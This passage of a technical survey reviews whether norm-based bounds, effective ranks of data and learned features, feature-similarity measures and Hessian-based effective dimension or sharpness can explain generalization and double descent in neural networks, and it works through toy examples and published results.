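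The test of this measure used AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization, once with true labels and once with random ones. In both cases, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalization gap, unlike the plain Euclidean norm of the weights. Late in training, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

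The margins alone were no better, since their distributions looked similar for true and random labels. When divided by the spectral complexity and the input size, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. By the same measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Penalizing the squared weights hardly changed the normalized margins.

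### Random labels, mixed labels and wider networks

Neyshabur and colleagues compared four norm-based measures on VGG, another image classifier, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Each measure divides a norm by the margin, which they defined as the value that 5% of the training examples fall below. Two of the norms are computed by taking a norm of each layer's weight matrix and multiplying the results. One uses the spectral norm, and the other uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The other two are path norms, which multiply the weights along each route from an input to an output, then add up either the absolute values or the squares of these products.

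Every network in the comparison had zero training error. All four measures were higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. A measure of learned complexity should behave this way, because a network has to memorize each extra random label, while one that has found the real pattern can fit an extra true label with little change.

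In a subtler experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of images with random labels. All the networks fitted the correctly labelled images equally well, and they fitted the random labels too. Test error rose with the number of random labels, and so did the norm-based measures. The parameter count and Efron's degrees of freedom cannot reflect this rise in error, since both give the same value to every network in the series.

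The results were worse when the size of the network varied. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but test error continued to fall as they added more. All the norm-based measures also fell up to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius measure and the path norm based on absolute values increased, and the spectral norm increased somewhat beyond 512 units. The path norm based on squares kept falling, but the bound that justifies it also contains the number of hidden units, and with that factor included, the measure no longer explained the improvement. These measures therefore fail to explain why wider networks can generalize better, which is the same observation that discredited the parameter count.

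### Depth and rescaling

Multiplying the norms of the layers makes the bounds grow very quickly with depth. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product is about a million. Even if we ignore the second factor and set the input length and the margin to 1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than a trillion training examples. Bartlett's original bound also rises steeply with depth. Multiplying the norms is like assuming that the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after stretching, with the direction the next layer stretches most, but the layers of a trained network may line up much less closely.

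A different problem is that the same function can have many norms. Suppose a ReLU network has one input, one output and two hidden units, each with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. For positive x, each unit contributes 3 × 2x, so the output is 12x. If we multiply the incoming weight of one unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output stays the same for every x. The norms respond differently:

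| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 26 | 413 |
| Product of the two layers' norms | 12 | 60.6 |
| Path norm based on squares | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Multiplying a whole layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 would leave the product of the layers' norms unchanged but not the sum of squared weights. Only path norms are unaffected by both changes, because the factors cancel along every path through the network. Neyshabur and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer path norms, but the experiment with wider networks shows that they are not sufficient.

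### Bounds that grow with more data

A generalization bound should fall as the training set grows, because the generalization gap usually does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds can rise instead. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. To make runs comparable, they stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

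Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). Over the same range, the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. These increases outweighed the division by √n, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by another group grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would divide the test error by 3.3 and multiply the bounds by at least 6.6. A bound based on the VC dimension and the number of parameters is also far too large, but it falls in proportion to 1/√n.

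Changing the reference point didn't help. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples, and the distance between them also grew with n. The networks therefore spread out as the data increase, and no fixed center stays close to all of them. The bounds improved when each update used a larger batch, so the growth is not inevitable. But a complexity measure whose dependence on n changes with the batch size is hard to use as a replacement for p.

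### The argument against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the proof method behind nearly all these bounds. Such a proof defines a class of functions, for example all those with a norm up to B, and shows that for almost every training set, every function in the class has similar training and test error. A natural response to Zhang and colleagues' experiment was to shrink the class to functions that training is likely to find. Nagarajan and Kolter show that in some cases even the smallest possible class, consisting only of the classifiers that training produces, is still too large for this method to give a useful bound.

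Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, which determines its label y of ±1, and a noise part with a very large number of dimensions. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise part has a squared length of about 32. Training starts from zero and adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. We can work out the margins:

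1. The signal part of the weights is 2nu. On any input, it contributes 2nu·2yu to the output, or 4y, so it adds 4 to the margin.

2. The noise part of the weights is the sum of the training inputs' noise parts, each multiplied by its label. In so many dimensions, a new input's noise is almost perpendicular to this sum. It adds almost nothing, so the margin on new inputs is about 4 and the classifier is nearly always right.

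3. A training input's own noise is one of the terms in the sum, and it adds about 32. The margin on training inputs is about 36.

4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input but keep its signal and its label. The noise then contributes −32, and the margin is about −28. The classifier gets every example in this reversed training set wrong.

The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence proof may exclude a small share δ of unlucky training sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all training sets, neither the set nor its reversed version is excluded. For at least one such pair, the class contains a classifier that has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in one of the two sets. The proven bound on the difference between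 training and test error must therefore be close to 1, which makes it worthless, even though the actual difference is close to zero.

The norm bound fails in the same example. The weight vector has a length of about 6√n, the inputs have a length of about 5.7 and the training margin is 36, so BR/(γ√n) is about 0.94 for every n, and collecting more data does not improve the bound. Deleting the noise part of the weights would leave a classifier with only a few weights and a good bound, but that bound would not explain why the original classifier generalizes.

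Nagarajan and Kolter checked for a similar effect in an ordinary neural network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a training set as likely as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points. The noise-fitting model with 1,000 parameters behaves similarly around its noisy labels.

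### Replies to the argument

Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns whether a problem can be learned, which requires success on every possible distribution of data. Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution, and a method can generalize in that setting without uniform convergence.

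Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization. They argue that unregularized networks are the main puzzle, but many networks in practical use are regularized.

More importantly, the argument applies only to two-sided guarantees, which limit how far training error can be from test error in either direction. The classifier does much worse on the reversed training set than on new data, which violates a two-sided guarantee. But users only need to know that test error will not be much higher than training error, and a one-sided guarantee of this could survive. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that possibility but think a one-sided guarantee is hard to obtain with existing techniques. They show that the same problem affects even PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern randomly perturbed models and usually take a one-sided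 form.

Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calculating the expected test error directly. This requires no guarantee about other functions or training sets, but it is possible only for models simple enough to solve.

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) propose an alternative measure for fully connected deep networks, the Riemannian Dimension. It gives each trained network its own complexity, based on how many directions the network's learned features occupy. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered bounds that assign a different value to each function, and showed that these also fail if they must hold in both directions on all allowed training sets. Their argument does not directly apply to Li and Xu's bound, which is one-sided and depends on the training set as well as the network. Li and Xu also report that their bound is orders of magnitude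 tighter than bounds based on products of norms, which they criticize for growing exponentially.

However, the complexity in their general theorem depends partly on the unknown distribution of the data. To calculate it from the training set alone, they have to assume that the directions in the training features adequately represent those in new data. They prove the bound under this assumption, but say that verifying the assumption from the properties of the features is a substantive open problem.

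## Can complexity be read from the spectrum of the data and the learned features?

Li and Xu's bound for deep networks depends on how many directions the learned features occupy. Theorists had already used similar counts in linear regression, where the features are fixed and the theory is much more complete. These counts help explain when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well.

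### Counting directions by their variance

The covariance matrix of a set of features holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one of them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues. For example, if two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Most of the variation lies along the direction in which both features rise together, so the data are nearly one-dimensional.

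The effective dimension counts directions but gives weak ones less weight:

effective dimension = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue and α is a chosen scale. A direction with variance far above α counts as almost 1, and one with variance far below α counts as almost 0. This is the formula for the degrees of freedom of ridge regression, with the true variances in place of those in the sample, and Bach treats the two names as synonyms.

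Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, use two effective ranks that need no α. They sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, set aside the first k, and measure how evenly the variance is spread over the rest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks equal the number of those eigenvalues. Otherwise both ranks are smaller than that number, and R_k lies between r_k and its square. When k = 0, r_k is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) identifies as the usual effective rank in statistics.

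The four features in the earlier ridge example had variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, which give an r₀ of 1.6, an R₀ of 2.1 and an effective dimension of 2.4 at α = 1. Ordinary least squares still has 4 degrees of freedom, because it fits noise along weak directions as fully as along strong ones. The effective dimension equals 4 only at α = 0. The effective ranks equal p only when all the variances are equal, and changing one feature's units changes them but not the least-squares predictions. They are therefore poor replacements for p in ordinary regression. They are meant to predict the error of the minimum-norm solution when there are more features than examples.

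### When fitting noise does little harm

Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels exactly but its excess test error still approaches zero as the training set grows. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem shows when this happens in minimum-norm regression. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. If k* exceeds a certain fraction of n, or no such k exists, the expected excess error is at least a fixed multiple of σ². Otherwise, the part of the expected excess error that comes from noise lies between fixed multiples of

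σ² × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The theorem does not give the values of its constants, which depend on the shape of the input distribution but not on n or the spectrum. It assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent variables without heavy tails.

The k* strong directions behave like the features in ordinary least squares and cost about σ²/n each. The many weak directions absorb the remaining noise, and we can see why this costs so little by considering them alone:

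1. Let T be the sum of the weak eigenvalues. If many of them are similar, the weak parts of the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, as in the noise-fitting example at p = 1000, and each has a squared length of about T.

2. To fit each label, the minimum-norm solution therefore adds the input, multiplied by the label and divided by T, to the coefficient vector.

3. Along a direction with variance λ, the resulting coefficient is a sum of n independent terms. Its variance is nσ²λ/T².

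4. New inputs also have variance λ along that direction, so it adds nσ²λ²/T² to the expected error. The sum over all weak directions is σ²n/R, where R is the effective rank of the weak directions.

In the noise-fitting example, every eigenvalue is 1, so r₀ and R₀ both equal p. At p = 1000, n/R₀ is 0.1, close to the exact excess error of 0.11. The approximation is worse at p = 200, where it gives 0.5 instead of 1.01, and fails at p = 110, where it gives 0.91 instead of 11.1. With so few spare directions, the training inputs are no longer nearly perpendicular. The theorem's condition that r_k exceed n by a factor of b accounts for this.

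Like effective model complexity, an effective rank can't serve as a penalty, because far above the interpolation threshold, having more directions makes the fitted noise less harmful.

### One benign spectrum and two harmful ones

A large R limits only the error from noise. The weak directions also affect how well the solution fits the signal, because they act like a ridge penalty on the strong directions. As T grows, the solution fits more of each label through the weak parts of the inputs, and that part of the fit does not carry over to new inputs. Bartlett and colleagues' bound on the error from the signal is small only if r₀ is small compared with n. Benign overfitting thus requires a small effective rank for the whole spectrum and a large one for its tail.

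The table compares three spectra for n = 100, with noise of variance 1 and a signal of variance 1 confined to five of the strongest directions. The last two columns use large-sample formulas from random matrix theory.

| Variances along the directions | r₀/n | k*/n + n/R | Excess error from noise | Share of signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1, then 10,000 of 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.053 | 0.9% |
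| 10,005 of 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.016 | k* is about n or more | 0.99 | under 0.01% |

Only the spectrum with five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones is benign. The model has 10,005 parameters and fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its error from noise is 5/94, or 0.053, the same as that of ordinary least squares on the five strong features. With 10,005 equal variances, noise adds even less error, but the model learns almost none of the signal. With variances of 1/i², the model captures the signal, but r_k is only about k + 1.5, so there are never enough weak directions to absorb the noise, and test error is about twice the noise level.

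*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) describes the same two failures in general terms, as variance from a poorly spread tail and bias from a signal in unfavorable directions. Dar and colleagues also stress that the signal must lie almost entirely along the strong directions. They simplify the noise term to a multiple of σ²[s/n + n/(p − s)] for s strong directions and p − s much weaker ones.

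The effective rank of the tail does not depend on its overall scale, so it cannot be used to measure how much signal the model loses. If we raise the variance of each of the 10,000 weak directions from 0.001 to 0.1, their effective rank stays at 10,000, but the share of the signal the model misses rises from 0.9% to 83%.

### How common are benign spectra?

With infinitely many directions and a fixed spectrum, overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of spectra. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a), with a above 1, the large-sample formula gives an excess error from noise that settles at (a − 1)σ², which is σ² for a = 2 and 0.1σ² for a = 1.1. This error approaches zero only as a approaches 1, when the eigenvalues fall just fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Bartlett and colleagues prove that eigenvalues proportional to 1/(i × log^β(i + 1)) are benign when β is above 1, but that they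 are not benign with any other power of i.

Even then, *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) finds that both noise terms shrink only in proportion to 1/log n, so halving their value at 1,000 examples would take about a million examples.

Benign overfitting is much more common when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. For example, overfitting is harmful when the eigenvalues simply fall exponentially, but adding a little independent noise to every feature gives each direction a small extra variance. Overfitting then becomes benign as long as the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard such high-dimensional, finite spectra as the typical benign case.

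Later work distinguishes three outcomes. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) classifies overfitting as benign if the excess error vanishes, tempered if it settles at a positive level, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Overfitting is tempered for the spectrum 1/i². Researchers have also used the kernel's spectrum to identify all three regimes in kernel regression, which is linear regression on features defined by a similarity function between inputs (the kernel).

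Other extensions change the rule for choosing among exact fits. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the effective-rank conditions from the Euclidean norm to any other norm. The 2026 paper on ℓ_q norms, which sum the q-th powers of the absolute coefficients, splits the features into a part that estimates the signal and a part that absorbs the noise. When all features have equal variance, its conditions guarantee benign overfitting only for a signal that shrinks to zero, so they do not cover the noise-fitting example with a signal of fixed strength.

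Nobody knows the true covariance matrix exactly, and small errors in it might turn a benign spectrum into a harmful one. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) proves that a change confined to k directions, however large, moves the variance by at most 3k/n. With n = 10,000 examples and a change in ten directions, the bound is 0.003. Its predictions were accurate on random features of real images wherever the random-matrix approximation held. The paper also documents one structured change to the features for which any theory based only on the spectrum must fail.

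### What these ranks leave out

Effective ranks depend on the data and the features, not on the coefficients that training produces. In the noise-fitting example with 1,000 parameters, R₀ is 1,000 whether SGD starts from zero or from the random vector that raises the excess error from 0.11 to 9.11. The ranks also do not depend on the labels, so with fixed features they would be the same for true and random labels.

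Bartlett and colleagues discuss one way to extend their theorem to neural networks, using very wide networks that can stay so close to their starting weights that their output is almost a linear function of the parameters. The features of this linear model are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, and the similarity function they define is the neural tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues can decay slowly and its dimension is finite but very large, as benign overfitting requires. However, these features are not a linear transformation of independent variables, so the theorem does not apply. Bartlett and colleagues also call the setting somewhat unrealistic. Ordinary networks change their features during training, so a measure of learned complexity has to examine the trained features.

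### Directions in a network's learned features

Li and Xu apply the idea to each layer of a trained, fully connected network. Let F be the matrix of features that enter a layer, with one row per feature and one column per training example. The eigenvalues of FFᵀ measure how strongly the training examples vary, around zero, along each direction. For a loss between 0 and 1, the informal version of Li and Xu's bound is

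test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/n) × sum over layers of (d_in + d_out) × d_eff )

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. The sign ≲ leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. Their effective dimension, d_eff, differs from the smooth sum used in ridge regression. It keeps only the eigenvalues λ that are at least nε²/(2R²), where R limits the size of the weights and ε sets the resolution, and adds up

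½ log(8R²λ/(nε²))

A direction at the cutoff contributes about 0.69, and stronger directions contribute slowly increasing amounts.

The measure counts feature directions because a change in a layer's weights affects the output only through its product with the incoming features. If all the features lie in 15 directions, changing the weights along any other direction has no effect. It takes 15 numbers per output to specify the weights along those directions, and roughly another 15 per input to specify the directions themselves. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but with 15 active directions it contributes only about 2,000 × 15, or 30,000, to the measure, ignoring logarithms. If the features use all 1,000 directions, the layer contributes 2 million, twice its number of weights, so the measure improves on the parameter count only when the network compresses its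 features.

The full version, the Riemannian Dimension, also includes the factor by which later layers can magnify a change. It therefore depends on norms again, but mainly through their logarithms if the spectrum decays quickly. The VC dimension of such networks is at most of order PL log P, where P is the number of weights and L the number of layers. Each layer's contribution to P is the product of two widths. Li and Xu's bound replaces one of those widths with the effective dimension and has no explicit factor of L.

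They trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, varying the width of most hidden layers, and ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10. These are some of their results:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generalization gap (points) | VC estimate (millions) | Riemannian Dimension (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 | 2.05 | 930 | 64.3 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 | 1.86 | 1,345 | 53.2 |
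| MNIST, width 4,096 | 114.9 | 2.10 | 21,330 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 7.52 | 67 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 | 6.95 | 193 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 | 6.37 | 651 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 | 5.76 | 2,723 | 2.6 |

As the networks grew, the parameter count and the VC estimate increased, while the Riemannian Dimension fell, except between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, where it rose. The generalization gap also fell for the ResNets, but it showed no clear trend on MNIST, so there was no trend there for the Riemannian Dimension to match. Its success on the ResNets is also hard to separate from the effect of depth, because any quantity that falls with depth would match most of the pattern.

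The Riemannian Dimensions are far too large for the bound to give a useful guarantee. The loss cannot exceed 1, but with 60,000 training images, a Riemannian Dimension of 48 million makes the square root in the bound about 28. For ResNet-110, with 50,000 images, the square root is about 7. All the ResNets have a Riemannian Dimension larger than their number of parameters, partly because the formula is for fully connected layers and ignores that convolutional layers reuse the same weights across an image.

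The effective ranks of individual layers are more informative. In the MNIST networks, the last hidden layers used about 12 to 15 directions at almost every width, even when 4,096 were available, so widening them added parameters but hardly any active directions. Most of the fall in the total rank, from 4,970 to 3,908, came from an earlier layer with a fixed width of 2,048. Li and Xu also found that the ranks fell sharply during training after a short initial phase.

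The ranks for the deepest ResNets are harder to interpret. For ResNet-110, even the input images had an effective rank of 0 out of 3,072, although the network classified about 94% of the test images correctly. The images vary in some direction, so this zero must come from the scale factor that multiplies their eigenvalues. Li and Xu used the product of the later layers' spectral norms in place of the true magnification. They note that this gives a valid upper bound only if the product is at least as large as the true magnification for all the relevant nearby weights. A ResNet also has connections that bypass its layers, so the product may greatly understate how much of the input gets through.

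### Directions missing from the training sample

To compute the bound from the training set alone, Li and Xu have to assume that the training features represent new data well enough. New data must not vary much more than the training data along the directions that count as active in the training sample, and it must stay below a fixed multiple of the cutoff along all other directions. Both conditions must hold for every layer, every scale and every set of weights up to the allowed size.

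The linear noise-fitting example shows how the second condition can fail. With 1,000 features, the 100 training inputs span only 100 directions, so at a low cutoff their effective rank is 100. New inputs vary just as much along each of the 900 unseen directions, so the population's rank is 1,000. Learned features might be less prone to this failure, since a network can suppress directions it does not use. Li and Xu ask whether some regularity in the tails of the feature distribution would guarantee that the condition holds, and suggest sample splitting and cross-validation as alternatives.

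### Similarity between feature vectors

Allerbo and Schön use the features in a simpler way in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. If two inputs have almost parallel feature vectors, a model cannot easily give them unrelated predictions. If their feature vectors are perpendicular, the prediction for one places no restriction on the other. They define feature-similarity complexity as

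1 − mean of cos²(angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs)

This measure is 0 when all the feature vectors are parallel and approaches 1 when nearly all pairs are perpendicular. For k-nearest neighbors, the version computed from n training inputs is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1). With 100 examples and k = 5, that is about 0.96. It reaches 0 when k = n, because the model then predicts the same average everywhere.

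This measure equals exactly 1 − 1/R₀ if we rescale every feature vector to length 1 and calculate R₀ from the matrix of the features' mean squares and products. This is because the eigenvalues of that matrix sum to 1, and the sum of their squares is the mean squared cosine. Allerbo and Schön similarly show that, for samples, the measure equals a form of entropy of the eigenvalues.

In the noise-fitting example, a random feature vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared cosines with p perpendicular directions sum to 1, so each averages 1/p, and the complexity is 1 − 1/p:

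| Parameters | Feature-similarity complexity |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.980 |
| 90 | 0.989 |
| 110 | 0.991 |
| 200 | 0.995 |
| 1000 | 0.999 |

For independent features of equal variance, the measure agrees with the parameter count p, which we can recover as 1/(1 − complexity). Like the parameter count, the measure keeps rising past the interpolation threshold and is the same for every exact fit that uses the same features.

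### Double descent on the new axis

Allerbo and Schön repeated several of Belkin and colleagues' experiments and plotted test error against their own measure. Double descent remained for random Fourier features and random forests. In both cases the measure keeps rising with model size, so plotting against it instead of size stretches the curve but cannot remove its peak. For forests, they also prove that averaging different trees gives a more complex model than a single tree.

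For neural networks and gradient boosting, double descent disappeared when test error was plotted against measured complexity. In the CIFAR experiment described earlier, the largest networks had lower measured complexity than some smaller ones, so the curve turned back to the left during the second descent. Boosting showed the same pattern as tree depth increased. Allerbo and Schön suggest that high-capacity models can adapt to the data more easily, without becoming more complex than necessary. Their measure does not incorporate test error, unlike the measures they criticize as circular, so the leftward turn is a real finding about these models.

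However, the finding depends on how Allerbo and Schön combine complexity over training. Networks and boosted trees change their features as they learn, and the features at each step are taken to be the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Allerbo and Schön then average the complexity over the steps, weighting each step by how much it reduced the training loss. If the complexity is 0.5 while the loss falls from 1 to 0.1, and 0.9 while the loss falls from 0.1 to 0, the weighted average is 0.54, although the finished model's features have a complexity of 0.9.

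They justify the weighting by arguing that a complex final phase contributes little if a simple model has already removed nearly all the error. This is reasonable when the labels are clean, but when they are noisy, the model may memorize the noise while removing the last part of the training loss, which can do much of the damage to its predictions. In their networks, complexity generally rose during training after an initial dip. A larger network that removes most of its loss in the early steps could therefore have a low weighted average even if its final features are as complex as those of a smaller network. Plotting test error against the complexity of the final features would help to distinguish this case from one in which the larger network's final features are simpler.

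The weights also exclude steps on which the loss rises. If the loss rises by 0.01 and then falls back, the fall adds weight to that stage of training even though the loss is no lower than before. For the networks, Allerbo and Schön computed the complexity every fifth epoch on 20 randomly chosen training examples. Small samples do not bias the measure when the features are fixed, but they make individual values noisy.

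### Model complexity or function complexity?

Allerbo and Schön present their measure as a measure of model complexity, which corresponds to capacity, rather than function complexity. Like Rademacher complexity, it does not change when a ridge penalty makes the fitted function smoother, because the penalty does not change the features. For the same reason, a hard limit on the size of the coefficients does not affect the measure unless we rewrite the limit as part of the features.

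The distinction is clear for models with fixed features but not for neural networks. A network's features depend on its labels, starting weights and training steps, and so does the weighted average. Allerbo and Schön acknowledge that the average depends on the whole training procedure. The same architecture could have different averages for true and random labels, whereas a pure measure of capacity would be the same for both. When double descent remains for random features but vanishes for neural networks, part of the reason may be that the axis measures capacity for random features but partly reflects learning for neural networks.

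## Do the curvature and volume of good solutions show how many parameters matter?

Effective ranks count directions in the data or the features, but we can also count directions among the parameters. Akaike's rule already counts the two parameters in the model (a + b)x as one. Several measures of complexity build on this idea by counting a parameter, or a combination of parameters, only if changing it changes the loss, the error that training minimizes.

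### Counting curved directions

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and at a minimum its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves upward along them. Moving a distance t from the minimum along a direction with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ht²/2. For the model (a + b)x, with half the mean squared error as the loss and inputs whose mean square is 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The loss rises when a and b increase together and does not change when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount.

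In 1992 the physicist David MacKay used these eigenvalues to define an effective number of parameters for neural networks:

effective dimension = h₁/(h₁ + α) + h₂/(h₂ + α) + …

Here the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the whole training set, and 1/α is the variance we assign to each parameter before seeing any data. The data reduce the variance along a direction to 1/(h + α), so they remove a fraction h/(h + α) of it. In linear regression, the sum equals Efron's degrees of freedom for a ridge penalty of matching strength.

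Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the measure for overparameterized networks. In a small test, they trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points in a two-dimensional spiral pattern. They moved the parameters a distance of about 10, half the length of the parameter vector, along the 500 flattest directions, and the network still classified every point the same way. Moving them only 0.1 along the three most curved directions changed the decision boundary substantially.

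### Width and depth in larger networks

In their main experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100 and found the usual double descent in test loss. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the effective dimension and the test loss both fell as width increased. They also varied the width and depth of a simpler convolutional network. Among the networks with a low training loss, deeper ones had a lower effective dimension and a lower test loss than wide, shallow ones, even with the same number of parameters.

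The table shows how several measures correlate with the generalization gap among networks with a training loss below 0.1. The two sharpness measures are higher when it takes less random noise in the weights to raise the training error by 0.1.

| Measure | ResNet18s of different widths | Convolutional networks of different widths and depths |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.91 |
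| Path norm based on squares | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of that path norm | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Sharpness, same noise for all weights | −0.86 | −0.89 |
| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The first sharpness measure has the wrong sign because noise of a given size per weight adds up to a larger total change in a larger network. Effective dimension and the logarithm of the path norm both did well, and the logarithm did better on the second set of networks. Maddox and colleagues, who introduced this logarithm, warn that its success depends heavily on which model sizes are compared.

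The same caution applies to the effective dimension. For the ResNets, they computed only the Hessian's 100 largest eigenvalues, reasoning that most of the others are close to zero. The sum therefore could not exceed 100, and the plotted values lie between roughly 80 and 94. These values show that a few of the leading directions became flatter as the networks grew, which is weaker evidence than a full count of the directions that matter.

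### No second descent in linear regression

Curth and colleagues object that the measure cannot explain double descent in linear regression, the setting that motivated it. Without a penalty, α is zero, so every curved direction counts as 1 and every flat one as 0. The sum is then the rank of the data matrix, which is the smaller of n and p. It stays at n past the interpolation threshold, as Efron's degrees of freedom do.

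A positive α does not help. Adding a feature to a linear model can raise the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian but never lower them, so with a fixed α the sum cannot fall. The noise-fitting example shows both cases, with the last column from large-sample formulas:

| Parameters | Effective dimension, no penalty | Effective dimension, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 43 |
| 90 | 90 | 68 |
| 110 | 100 | 77 |
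| 200 | 100 | 92 |
| 1000 | 100 | 99 |

Maddox and colleagues report a linear model whose effective dimension falls during the second descent. The model is fitted to 200 observations, with 20 informative features and a growing number of pure-noise features. The formula cannot produce that fall if α and the scale of the features are fixed, so the fall must come from some other choice in the calculation.

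Another problem is that the Hessian describes only the training loss, so a direction can be flat on the training data but still affect predictions on new inputs. In the noise-fitting example with 1,000 features, the random starting vector changes the final coefficients only along flat directions, so it raises the test error without changing the Hessian. In the spiral experiment, moving along flat directions did not harm predictions on new points, but 1,000 points cover a two-dimensional pattern far more densely than 100 points cover a space of 1,000 dimensions.

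### Sharpness and the rescaling argument

Sharpness, a simpler use of curvature, measures how quickly the loss rises around the trained parameters rather than how many directions are curved. It can be measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, by the Hessian's trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues), or by the largest rise in loss within a distance ε of the solution. The usual argument for flat minima is that their parameters need less precision, so the solution contains less information and should overfit less. Several experiments before 2017 had found that networks in flatter minima generalized better.

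In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that sharpness, under most definitions, can change while the function stays the same. Their argument concerns ReLU networks, but the model y = abx, also a toy example in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), is enough to illustrate it. If the true function is y = x, every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution. With the same loss and inputs as before, the Hessian at such a solution has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b².

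| Solution | Function | Largest eigenvalue | Effective dimension, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | y = x | 2 | 0.67 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | y = x | 100.01 | 0.99 |
| a = 100, b = 0.01 | y = x | 10,000 | 1.00 |

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network, as described earlier, has the same effect. Dinh and colleagues prove that this can make the largest eigenvalue as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In a deep network, it can do this to many eigenvalues. The version based on a distance ε fails too. If we rescale the layers until the first layer's weight vector has length ε, a change of size ε can set those weights to zero, which turns the network into a constant function.

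Measuring the size of the low-loss region instead of its curvature has the opposite problem. In the toy model, the solutions with ab close to 1 form a thin, endless strip along a hyperbola, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every nontrivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, so by this measure these minima are all equally flat.

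The proof shows that sharp solutions can generalize well, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Differences in sharpness may still be meaningful between networks that start from similar weights and train in the same way. But comparing sharpness means little unless the parametrization is fixed. Maddox and colleagues accept this limit for the effective dimension and compare it only between models with the same parametrization.

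### Sharpness that ignores rescaling

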